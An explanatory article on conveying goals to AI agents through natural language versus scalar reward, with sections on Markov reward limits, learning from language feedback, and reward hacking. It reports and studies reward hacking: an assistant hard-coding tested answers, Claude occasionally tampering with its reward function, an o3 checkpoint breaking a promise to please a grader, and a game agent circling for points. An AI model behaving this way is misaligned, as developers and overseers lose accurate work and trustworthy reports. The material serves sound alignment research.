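# Specifying an AI Agent's Goals: Natural Language Advice Compared with Scalar Reward

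## What does it mean to give an agent a goal in words, or as a reward?

Goal specification is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with how to convey to a system what a person wants it to do. The two main methods are to describe the goal in words, as people do when they type a request to a chatbot, and to give what the system does a numerical score, with higher scores for better results. With either method, the system can end up doing something nobody wanted.

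An *agent* is a system that receives observations (a camera image, the contents of a file) and chooses actions (a motor movement, a keystroke). Examples include a robot, a game-playing program, and a language model that can edit files and run programs. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. In current systems, the policy is usually a large neural network, and training sets the network's weights.

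A coding assistant will serve as a running example. A developer asks it to repair a function in a program that should return the last day of any month but returns 28 for February 2024, which had 29 days. Automated tests then compare the repaired function's answers with the correct ones for a number of dates. The assistant scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The goal therefore reaches the assistant through two *channels*, the request and the score. Neither fully conveys what the developer wants, which is a function that is right for every month of every year, with the rest of the program left alone.

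The 1 or 0 is a *reward*, a single number that the agent earns for an action, for a state of affairs or for a finished attempt. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that trains agents on such numbers. Many tasks pay out a reward at every step, so the aim is a high total over time, the *cumulative reward*. Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives

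G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.81 to the total. An agent in a maze that earns −1 for every step before the exit does best by leaving quickly, though nobody has told it which way to turn. The coding assistant's case is simpler because it receives its only reward at the end.

Language comes in more varieties. "Return 29 for February in leap years, and leave the other files alone" is an *instruction*, which states what to do or what to avoid. "Our invoices fall due on the date this function returns" is a *description*, which gives information about what matters or how the world works and leaves the choice of action to the agent. After the agent's first attempt, the developer might write a *correction*, such as "you now return 29 for February 1900, which had 28". The company may also keep a document of *written principles* for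 all its assistants, with a line like "never edit a test to make it pass".

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions with descriptions by modelling a mushroom forager with a knowledgeable guide. Each mushroom has features, such as a colour or stripes, and its reward is the sum of its features' values. An instruction names one mushroom to pick, which is part of a policy. A description gives the value of one feature, such as blue being worth −2, which is part of the reward function. A forager that takes an instruction literally picks the named mushroom where it grows and picks at random in patches without it. In simulations over 84 starting patches, the better form of advice depended on how long the forager acted alone. Instructions earned more when it had only one or two choices to make with the guide watching, and descriptions earned more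 as the number of unsupervised choices grew.

### From the advice taker to reward models

Alan Turing discussed both reward and language in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he imagined educating a "child machine" partly by reward and punishment. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate with the pupil, the amount of information that gets through cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A pupil learning a poem this way would have to guess the text as in Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". Turing proposed using reward to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, and then giving it orders, so that it would need far fewer rewards and punishments.

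John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) proposed the *advice taker*, a program whose behaviour people could improve "merely by making statements to it". The statements would be formulas of logic, probably in the predicate calculus, and the program would deduce their consequences and act on them. McCarthy contrasted this with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned from experience by adjusting the weight it gave to various features of a position. He thought no such scheme could discover anything as abstract as "the opposition", a strategic principle of the game. In his view, language was the only known way to express an abstraction, so a program would have to be capable of being told something before it could learn it.

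McCarthy also anticipated the forager's two kinds of advice, imperative and declarative. A machine can carry out imperative sentences faster, and it needs no prior knowledge to follow them. Declarative sentences draw on what the machine already knows, have consequences beyond what the speaker spelled out, and don't require the speaker to know the machine's present state. The proposal did not deal with ordinary English, whose vagueness and double meanings make a busy developer's request much easier to misread than a formula in logic.

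Reinforcement learning instead expresses an agent's goal as a number, the reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, gave the most general defence of this approach in the *reward hypothesis*, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single-number signal that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among assumptions that the field should relax.

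Even if every goal can be expressed as a reward function, a person still has to find that function. To address this difficulty, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a separate network, the *reward model*, should learn the function from people's feedback on what the agent did. The agent would then train on the rewards this model assigns. The plan separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. It assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

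Natural language and reward can be combined. Leike and colleagues suggested a reward model that takes a natural-language instruction as an input, so that the same behaviour would earn different rewards under different instructions. The instructions would serve as "human-readable task labels". People could also give feedback more efficiently in words, and might find it easier to predict how an agent generalises. To illustrate the efficiency, Leike and colleagues compared asking for coffee every morning at eight with making it oneself at eight for several days while the agent watches and infers the wish.

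### Reward as a goal and reward as a training signal

A reward can do two different jobs. One is to specify the goal, as it does for an agent that plans. Such an agent uses a model of its surroundings to predict where each course of action would lead, computes the reward for each prediction, and takes the course with the highest total. If someone replaces the reward with another, the agent's next plan changes. Leike and colleagues discuss a design of this kind, in which the agent consults the reward model during its search.

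The coding assistant learned differently. During training, it made many attempts at many repairs. Tests scored each attempt, and an algorithm used the scores to adjust the network's weights so that the actions in high-scoring attempts became more likely. The network did not need to receive the scores as input. After training, developers can turn off the scoring without changing how the assistant behaves. The reward here is a *training signal*, and the resulting policy may contain no representation of it.

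*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training an agent with reward need not make it seek reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever computation came just before. Those computations are about rubbish, grasping and bins, and need not be about the button. Training does select for high reward, but it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the room, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward. Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, and accepts that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent, maximises reward by definition.

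Language models have weakened part of the case. They learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there. Turner acknowledged this in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now thinks reward-directed agents are more likely than he did in 2022. But he distinguishes *specification gaming*, where an assistant satisfies the tests in an unintended way, such as by writing the expected answers into its code, from an agent rewriting its own reward function because it wants a higher reward. As evidence that the second behaviour is rare, Turner cited an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials after training that nudged it towards tampering.

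More recent evidence concerns a middle case, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

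The model late in the run represented its grader, and that representation guided its behavior. This falls short of tampering with a reward function, so Turner's narrower prediction may still hold. The run also had no safety training, so a released product may behave differently. But we can no longer assume that a reward shapes a language model and then has no further role.

Words can likewise guide an assistant either when it acts or during training. A request typed to a finished assistant is an input that leaves the weights unchanged, so its influence ends if the developer deletes it. During training, developers can turn corrections into training examples, or use a model to judge answers against a document of principles, as constitutional training does. The words then change the weights, and the assistant may follow a principle even when the document is not in its input.

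Today's chat models combine these uses in roughly the order Turing suggested. Developers train a network to predict text, adjust it with rewards from human judgements, reward models or automatic checks, and then release it to users who direct it in words. The assistant does what the developer asks partly because of those rewards. A comparison of instructions with reward in such a system must therefore account for how reward has already shaped the model's response to instructions.

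### Three places where a goal can go astray

Whether the goal is given in words or as a reward, a person turns an intention into a message, and the agent interprets the message and then acts. In an *expression error*, the person states the goal wrongly. In an *interpretation error*, the agent misreads a correct statement. In a *pursuit error*, the agent reads the statement correctly but pursues something else. The date function can go wrong in all three ways with either kind of message.

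| Error | Goal in words | Goal as a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | The developer writes that every year divisible by four is a leap year. The assistant codes that rule, and February 2100 gets a day too many. | The tests cover only 2023 and 2024. A list of those 24 answers earns full marks. |
| Interpretation | The project has two date functions. The developer means the one for invoices, and the assistant repairs the one for the calendar page. | In one attempt the assistant repairs the function and also changes the server's time zone. The score rises to 1, the assistant puts this down to the time zone, and it changes that setting on the next job as well. |
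| Pursuit | The assistant's notes restate the request correctly. It then writes code that recognises the tested dates, a habit it picked up from training on test scores. | The tests are thorough. The assistant runs them, sees two fail and submits the work anyway, because training left it with a habit of stopping early. |

Højmark and colleagues give a simple, clear example of a pursuit error when the goal is given in words. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model noted the request but disregarded it to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. For goals given as rewards, Leike and colleagues describe a "reward-result gap", in which even a correct reward produces the wrong behaviour because the agent explored too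 little or its training stalled.

These categories can overlap in practice. Code that recognises the tested dates appears twice above, as the result of a poor set of tests and as a departure from a clear request. Both descriptions can be true because the assistant received both the tests and the request, and whether we blame the tests or the assistant depends on which of the two we hold it to. Misreading a goal is even harder to distinguish from disregarding it when the goal is a reward. If a policy never represented its reward, it had no interpretation that could be right or wrong, and an observer can see only that its behaviour has diverged from the reward. When the goal is given in language, a model's written reasoning offers some evidence of how it understood the request, though Højmark and colleagues caution that such reasoning often does not correspond clearly to the final action.

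One channel *misleads less* than the other if it produces fewer errors along this path, or less harmful ones. A channel can do better on one of these measures and worse on the other. If an assistant repairs the wrong date function, the developer will probably notice within minutes. A list of 24 memorised answers passes every test on the day, but the first wrong invoice may not go out for months.

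## How much of a goal can each channel carry?

Suppose the developer also wants the dates in two files to follow the same format, and doesn't mind whether it is day first or month first. The developer can say this in one short English sentence, but can't express it in the form of reward that reinforcement learning most often uses.

### A goal that a Markov reward cannot express

That form is the *Markov reward*, which depends only on the agent's current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. In their setup, a designer sorts all of an agent's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses the designer's task if every acceptable policy earns a higher expected total than every unacceptable one. They proved that for some tasks, no such Markov reward exists.

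An example with two states and two actions is enough to show this. The assistant writes a date in file A and then another in file B, each time choosing day first (D) or month first (M). It reaches file B whatever it chose in file A. A Markov reward here consists of four numbers: a(D) and a(M) for the choices in file A, and b(D) and b(M) for those in file B.

| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
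|---|---|---|
| Day first in both | a(D) + b(D) | Yes |
| Month first in both | a(M) + b(M) | Yes |
| Day first, then month first | a(D) + b(M) | No |
| Month first, then day first | a(M) + b(D) | No |

The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to a(D) + a(M) + b(D) + b(M), and so do the totals of the two mixed policies. Because the sums are equal, no choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable policies earn more than both mixed ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both of file B's rewards by the same γ.

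Abel and colleagues studied the opposite task, where the agent must take a different action in each state, and found that no Markov reward can express it under any discount factor or any transitions between states. Their proof also implies that a Markov reward can express a task only if one can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. The date-format task fails this condition because changing the format in one file alone creates a mismatch.

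The developer could settle for a reward of 1 for each day-first date. Day first in both files earns 2, the mixtures earn 1, and month first in both earns 0. This works as long as the assistant can use day first in both files. If file A already has month-first dates that the assistant can't change, the reward will lead it to write day first in file B, creating the mismatch the developer wanted to avoid.

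To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets may be a poor guide to what people ask for, and some of the failures are technicalities, as when an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. If we ignore unreachable states, a designer with a single policy in mind can always find a suitable reward. One such reward, given in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), is +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise.

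A Markov reward can fail to express a goal when several behaviours are acceptable and the right choice in one state depends on the choice in another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that under a Markov reward, any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

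Abel and colleagues also found that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will act in.

### Adding memory

One reply is to let the reward depend on the past. If the state records which format file A uses, then there are two states for file B, "B after day first" and "B after month first", and the designer can give a reward of 1 for the matching format in each. Abel and colleagues anticipated this reply but took the set of states as given. They doubted that an agent could learn a reward that depends on its whole history, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

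A *reward machine* keeps only as much of the past as the task needs. It has a fixed number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and outputs a reward at each move. For the two files, three internal states are enough: nothing written yet, day first in file A, and month first in file A. As *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains, this memory makes the reward Markov again, so ordinary learning algorithms still work. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), the machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. These include sequences, loops and conditions, but not an open-ended count of how often the agent has reached some state.

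*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out how far memory can go in principle. It starts from a person's preferences over whole histories, including gambles between them. Some reward expresses these preferences if they satisfy four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- The person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- The preferences contain no cycles.
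- Mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- For any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Every history h then has a utility u(h), and the reward for the next step t is the utility that the step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Computing this reward may require a complete memory of the history. A Markov reward is enough only if the preferences satisfy a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same first step before two possible futures can weaken the preference between them, by a factor between 0 and 1, but can never reverse it. The developer's date format preferences violate this axiom, because the developer prefers day first in file B if file A uses day first, but month first if file A uses month first.

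Memory doesn't help when a person's preferences violate the first of the four axioms. Someone may think that neither justice nor mercy is better than the other, but that they aren't equally good either. Any reward function gives each a number, so it has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. For this reason, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends that researchers be open to other languages for goals. A sentence can leave the comparison open, although an agent that has to act will end up settling it.

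The restriction to Markov rewards matters little for the coding assistant, because developers usually score a finished attempt. A grader with access to both files can check whether the formats match. But the assistant then gets a single number for a long series of actions, which may contain very little information about what to change.

### Opening a lock

Suppose an agent has to open a lock with a four-digit code, and someone who knows the code comments on each try. If the comments are only "right" or "wrong", the agent has to try codes one by one and may need all 10,000 tries. If the person tells it which digits in each try are right, ten tries are enough. The agent enters 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888, notes where each digit belongs, puts a 9 in any remaining position, and enters the result. If the person states the code in a sentence beforehand, the agent needs one try.

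We can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking out one code from 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, as *STRIDE* (2026) points out, and attempts with quite different mistakes get the same score. On the first try at the lock, the reward carries only about 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be "wrong". Comments on each digit would carry about 1.9 bits in total on that try.

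Numbers could convey the same comments. The list 1, 0, 0, 1 has the same content as "the first and last digits are right". Even a single number helps a lot if it is the count of correct digits, since an agent that changes one digit at a time can then open the lock in at most 34 tries. The sentence "that's not it, try again" contains no more information than a score of zero. Language has the advantage only because people usually put more information into a sentence than into a score.

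### A theory of learning from language feedback

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, developed a mathematical model of this kind of learning. In each of T rounds, an agent picks an action from a finite set. The action has a reward between 0 and 1, but the agent never observes it and receives feedback in words instead. The agent's *regret* is the reward it misses by not choosing the best action every time:

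Regret(T) = sum over all T rounds of (best possible reward − expected reward of the agent's choice)

A *hypothesis* is a text that describes the situation fully enough to determine the reward for every action and the feedback that would follow it. The lock has one hypothesis for each possible code. A *verifier* compares each hypothesis with the feedback and gives it a loss, which is 0 if the two are consistent and positive, up to 1, if they conflict. If the agent enters 5555 and is told that only the first digit is right, the hypothesis 5123 gets a loss of 0 and 4123 gets a positive loss. A hypothesis with a loss of 0 can still be false.

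Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its *transfer eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for each action, some two hypotheses predict clearly different rewards but are hard to tell apart from the feedback on earlier actions. Rewards are clearly different if they differ by more than a chosen tolerance ε. Two hypotheses are hard to tell apart if, when one generates the feedback and the verifier scores the other against it, the expected loss above the lowest that any hypothesis could get adds up to at most ε² over the earlier actions.

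Guessing a hidden string of 20 zeros and ones shows how much the dimension depends on the kind of feedback. If only an exact match earns a reward, the agent has 2²⁰ strings to search, or about a million. If the feedback instead marks each symbol in a guess as right or wrong, the agent can find the whole string after one comment by flipping the wrong symbols, so the dimension is 1.

Xu and colleagues also consider a problem, such as a proof, that has L successive steps and S options at each step. The table lists their four kinds of feedback. The lock is the case where L is 4 and S is 10.

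| Feedback after a failed attempt | Dimension grows in proportion to | Tries that always suffice for the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | S to the power L | 10,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 37 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 5 |
| The full solution | Constant | 2 |

In these examples, agents learn exponentially faster from language feedback because only a complete solution earns any reward, while the feedback addresses its parts. Partial credit would narrow the gap, as it does for the lock when the reward is the number of correct digits. Xu and colleagues also proved that, by their measure, language feedback is never harder to learn from than reward if the verifier can use it to distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards.

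Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps a set of hypotheses and in each round removes those whose average loss is clearly above the lowest. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it finds the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under that one. The regret is at most of the order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can distinguish. The formula leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and sixteen times as many rounds halve the bound. Standard methods that learn from reward do better on this count, with a bound that grows as √T, so that four times as many rounds are enough. Xu and colleagues put the slower rate down to how little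 they assume about the verifier, and recover √T when its loss is a squared error. In this theory, then, the advantage of language comes entirely from a smaller d.

The dimension can also make an easy problem look hard. If someone always names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, d can be infinite, yet HELiX solves the problem in one step. Xu and colleagues therefore have an upper limit on how hard it is to learn from language, but no matching lower limit. There are few guarantees outside this model. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it is still unclear when verbal feedback lets agents learn from fewer attempts. However, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect a denser training signal from text than from rare rewards.

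### When the agent misreads the feedback

The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. It also assumes that the agent knows what reward each hypothesis implies, so given a full description of the situation, the agent would already know what counts as success. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent interprets the feedback correctly on average, meaning that the true hypothesis gets the lowest expected loss.

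Under this last assumption, occasional random misreadings do little damage because they average out, but systematic ones don't. If the true hypothesis's average loss exceeds the lowest by Δ, the regret bound grows by order √Δ in every round, however long the agent continues. A Δ of 0.01 could add around 0.1 to the agent's regret per round. On the lock, a comment about particular digits gives the agent much more to misread than "wrong" does. An agent that counts digits from the right when the speaker counts from the left will probably discard the true code after the first useful comment, and later comments can't repair the mistake because HELiX never restores a hypothesis it has removed.

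In simple games, current methods come close to meeting the assumption. Xu and colleagues ran HELiX with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on Battleship and Minesweeper, where it did better than an agent that wrote down one hypothesis and one action per turn. They checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at about 96% of steps. But Battleship feedback has very little ambiguity, since it reports whether a shot hit or missed.

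*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) presents TRACE, an algorithm for cases where the interpretation of feedback is less reliable. TRACE treats a request as a set of hidden constraints, such as "from the 1990s" and "a comedy". When a user's reply seems to name a constraint, TRACE first makes several suggestions that satisfy it, and keeps the constraint only if no reply contradicts it.

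One of their experiments used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind that closely resembles the lock, with three positions and up to 20 colours. One version of TRACE used the feedback only to detect contradictions, and the other also used the constraints named in the feedback. With 20 colours, there were 60 candidate constraints. The first version tested 51 of them on average and solved 74% of games, while the second tested 18 and solved 99%. This fits their theory, in which the number of tests grows with the number of candidates when the agent can only detect contradictions. With named constraints, it grows with K/p, where K is the number of true constraints and p is the chance of extracting a missing one from a useful reply. The K/p result assumes that the agent never extracts a false constraint.

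Li and colleagues deliberately broke the assumption in a film-recommendation task. With the original feedback, TRACE succeeded in 90% of runs, and the best method that immediately adopted each constraint succeeded in 23%. When the researchers replaced each extracted constraint with a wrong one of the same type half of the time, the figures fell to 60% and 8%. Checking constraints before adopting them helps, but each check uses up suggestions, and it works only if the agent can recognise a contradiction. When Li and colleagues replaced a rule-based contradiction detector with a language model, in the version that didn't use names, the share of runs that ever reached an acceptable recommendation fell from 57% to 21%.

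### What a number does better

Constraints divide the options into allowed and forbidden but don't rank the allowed ones. A user who asks for a comedy from the 1990s may get one and still dislike it. Ratings from 1 to 5 would rank the comedies without the user having to explain what makes one better than another.

Numbers also specify how much of one thing to give up for another. "Be quick, but look after the walls" leaves a delivery robot to guess. If the robot loses 1 point for every second and 20 for every scuffed wall, it should take up to 20 extra seconds to avoid a scuff that would otherwise be certain, and up to 2 to avoid a 10% chance of one. A person could state the same trade-off in a sentence, but the robot would have to convert it to numbers before planning with it. Markov rewards need no such conversion. An agent can add them up over time and calculate the value of each state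 from the values of the states that follow, a method known as dynamic programming. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) attributes much of the history of rewards to this convenience and little of it to what rewards can express.

Exact weights are useful only if they are right, and few people know how many seconds of delay would be as bad as a scuffed wall. Asking people to compare options is one way to find out. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that preferences between gambles can encode exact magnitudes. If the robot's owner is indifferent between a guaranteed 2-second delay and a 10% chance of a scuff, and every second of delay matters equally, then a scuff is as bad as a 20-second delay.

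*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) combines verbal descriptions with preference comparisons. The designer starts with a description of the task in ordinary language, repeatedly asks what the stated objectives are for, and picks measurable outcomes to represent the answers. The designer then fits weights to people's stated preferences. This gives a range of weights consistent with those preferences, so the weights are only as exact as the answers people have given.

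Once the developer has written the tests, they can also score a million attempts with little effort and by the same standard every time. A person who spent one minute commenting on each of 10,000 attempts would need more than four working weeks. An electronic lock that accepts a thousand tries per second can be opened within ten seconds using only right-or-wrong feedback. More informative feedback reduces the number of attempts needed, but whether it reduces total effort depends on how much effort each attempt takes. Language models can write comments far more cheaply than people, but their comments contain errors, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* lists the effect of those errors on learning as an open theoretical problem.

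Finally, giving a score requires less knowledge. Anyone can see whether the lock has opened, but only someone who knows the code can comment on each digit.

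## How does a reward lead an agent away from the intended goal?

Some goals, such as opening a lock, can be measured exactly. Most are harder to measure, so the designer uses a *proxy reward*, which scores something that usually accompanies success, such as passing a set of tests. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, however the agent earned the score, so the agent can learn to exploit any difference between the proxy and the intended goal.

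OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

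Points for targets are a *shaping reward*, which a designer gives along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. In a potential-based design, every position has a value, such as the distance covered along the course, and the reward for a move is the change in that value. Discounting aside, a boat that gains a point for every metre forward and loses one for every metre back earns no net reward by circling.

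Rewarding the final result can fail too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. A better learning algorithm can make such failures more likely, because it may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss.

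### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. If one reward is the proxy and the other is the true reward, then switching between these policies can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

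One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. The table compares two proxy rewards that each leave something out.

| Robot's policy | True reward | Proxy counting attic and bedroom | Proxy counting only the attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen, and the attic half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

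The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks the first policy above the second, although the second has the higher true reward. The two-room proxy never reverses the true order of two policies as long as the robot either always cleans a room or never does. But if the robot can also clean a room some of the time, as in the last row, the two-room proxy is hackable too. It then ranks the first policy above the third, although the third has the higher true reward.

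Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general case. If a designer considers every policy, including those that choose actions by chance, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's total is a weighted sum, in which each action's reward is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action. If policies are points on a map, each reward is a hillside with a constant slope. When the two slopes point in even slightly different directions, some small change in policy goes up one and down the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because such changes are still possible among them. With a finite list of policies, the changes from one policy to another are larger, and useful unhackable proxies always exist.

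Skalse and colleagues stress that the theorem shows only that a proxy could go wrong, not that it will. Training may never come across the bad policy. The definition also counts harmless reversals, such as when a dishwashing agent would earn a low proxy reward for solving climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and proposes a threshold instead. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. Designers can meet this standard, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method of correcting a proxy so that it provably does.

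### How much optimisation is too much?

Even a hackable proxy may be useful for a while. *Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement of it, made with models from the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then trained language models on the smaller models' scores and checked the results against the gold model.

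For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where R is the improvement over the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting policy. To compute this divergence, one takes responses from the trained policy, works out the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become, and averages the results. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are illustrative values.

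| Distance d | True improvement R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 3.1 |
| 55 | About 0 |
| 70 | −4.3 |

The slope of the curve is a − b − b ln d. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at ln d = a/b − 1, which is 3 here, so d = e³, or about 20. Quality returns to its starting level where ln d = a/b, at d = e⁴, or about 55. Whatever the constants, this distance is e times the distance at the peak, or about 2.7 times. In these experiments d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run nearly three times as long as one stopped at the peak would lose all the quality it had gained. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to find the peak.

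Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to errors that grow as training moves the responses away from those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Well-behaved random noise unrelated to quality would not by itself explain the decline, because training would waste some effort on responses that scored well by chance, but quality would still rise. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality held up for longer. A penalty on KL divergence, which many developers use to keep a policy close to its starting point, only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. The formula fits poorly near d = 0, and Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating it to models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

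Later work has kept the general pattern and revised the details. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

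√min(K, ln M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model. While K is the smaller term, improvement rises with √K, which is Gao and colleagues' d. Once K passes ln M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm, so designers should set the permitted divergence according to how much data they have. Extra data raises the ceiling slowly. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law by selecting and reweighting existing responses, and it remains to be tested with a policy in training.

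*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that use a reward model to choose among finished responses. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that an imperfect proxy need not cause this pattern. For example, a proxy that scores every response three points too high still ranks the responses correctly, so optimising it does no damage.

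The distance at which quality falls also varies widely. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was then about 0.007, so d was less than 0.1. A designer therefore can't rely on a fixed safe distance and has to measure the true goal separately during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account by practitioners, describes a search agent whose reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of its answers that were exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

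### Which errors does training exploit?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in *verifiers*, the programs or models that decide whether an answer earns a reward, and concluded that the kind of error usually matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones. A right answer still earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the open model Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Other models are more sensitive to reversed rewards, and one collapsed when 30% were reversed.

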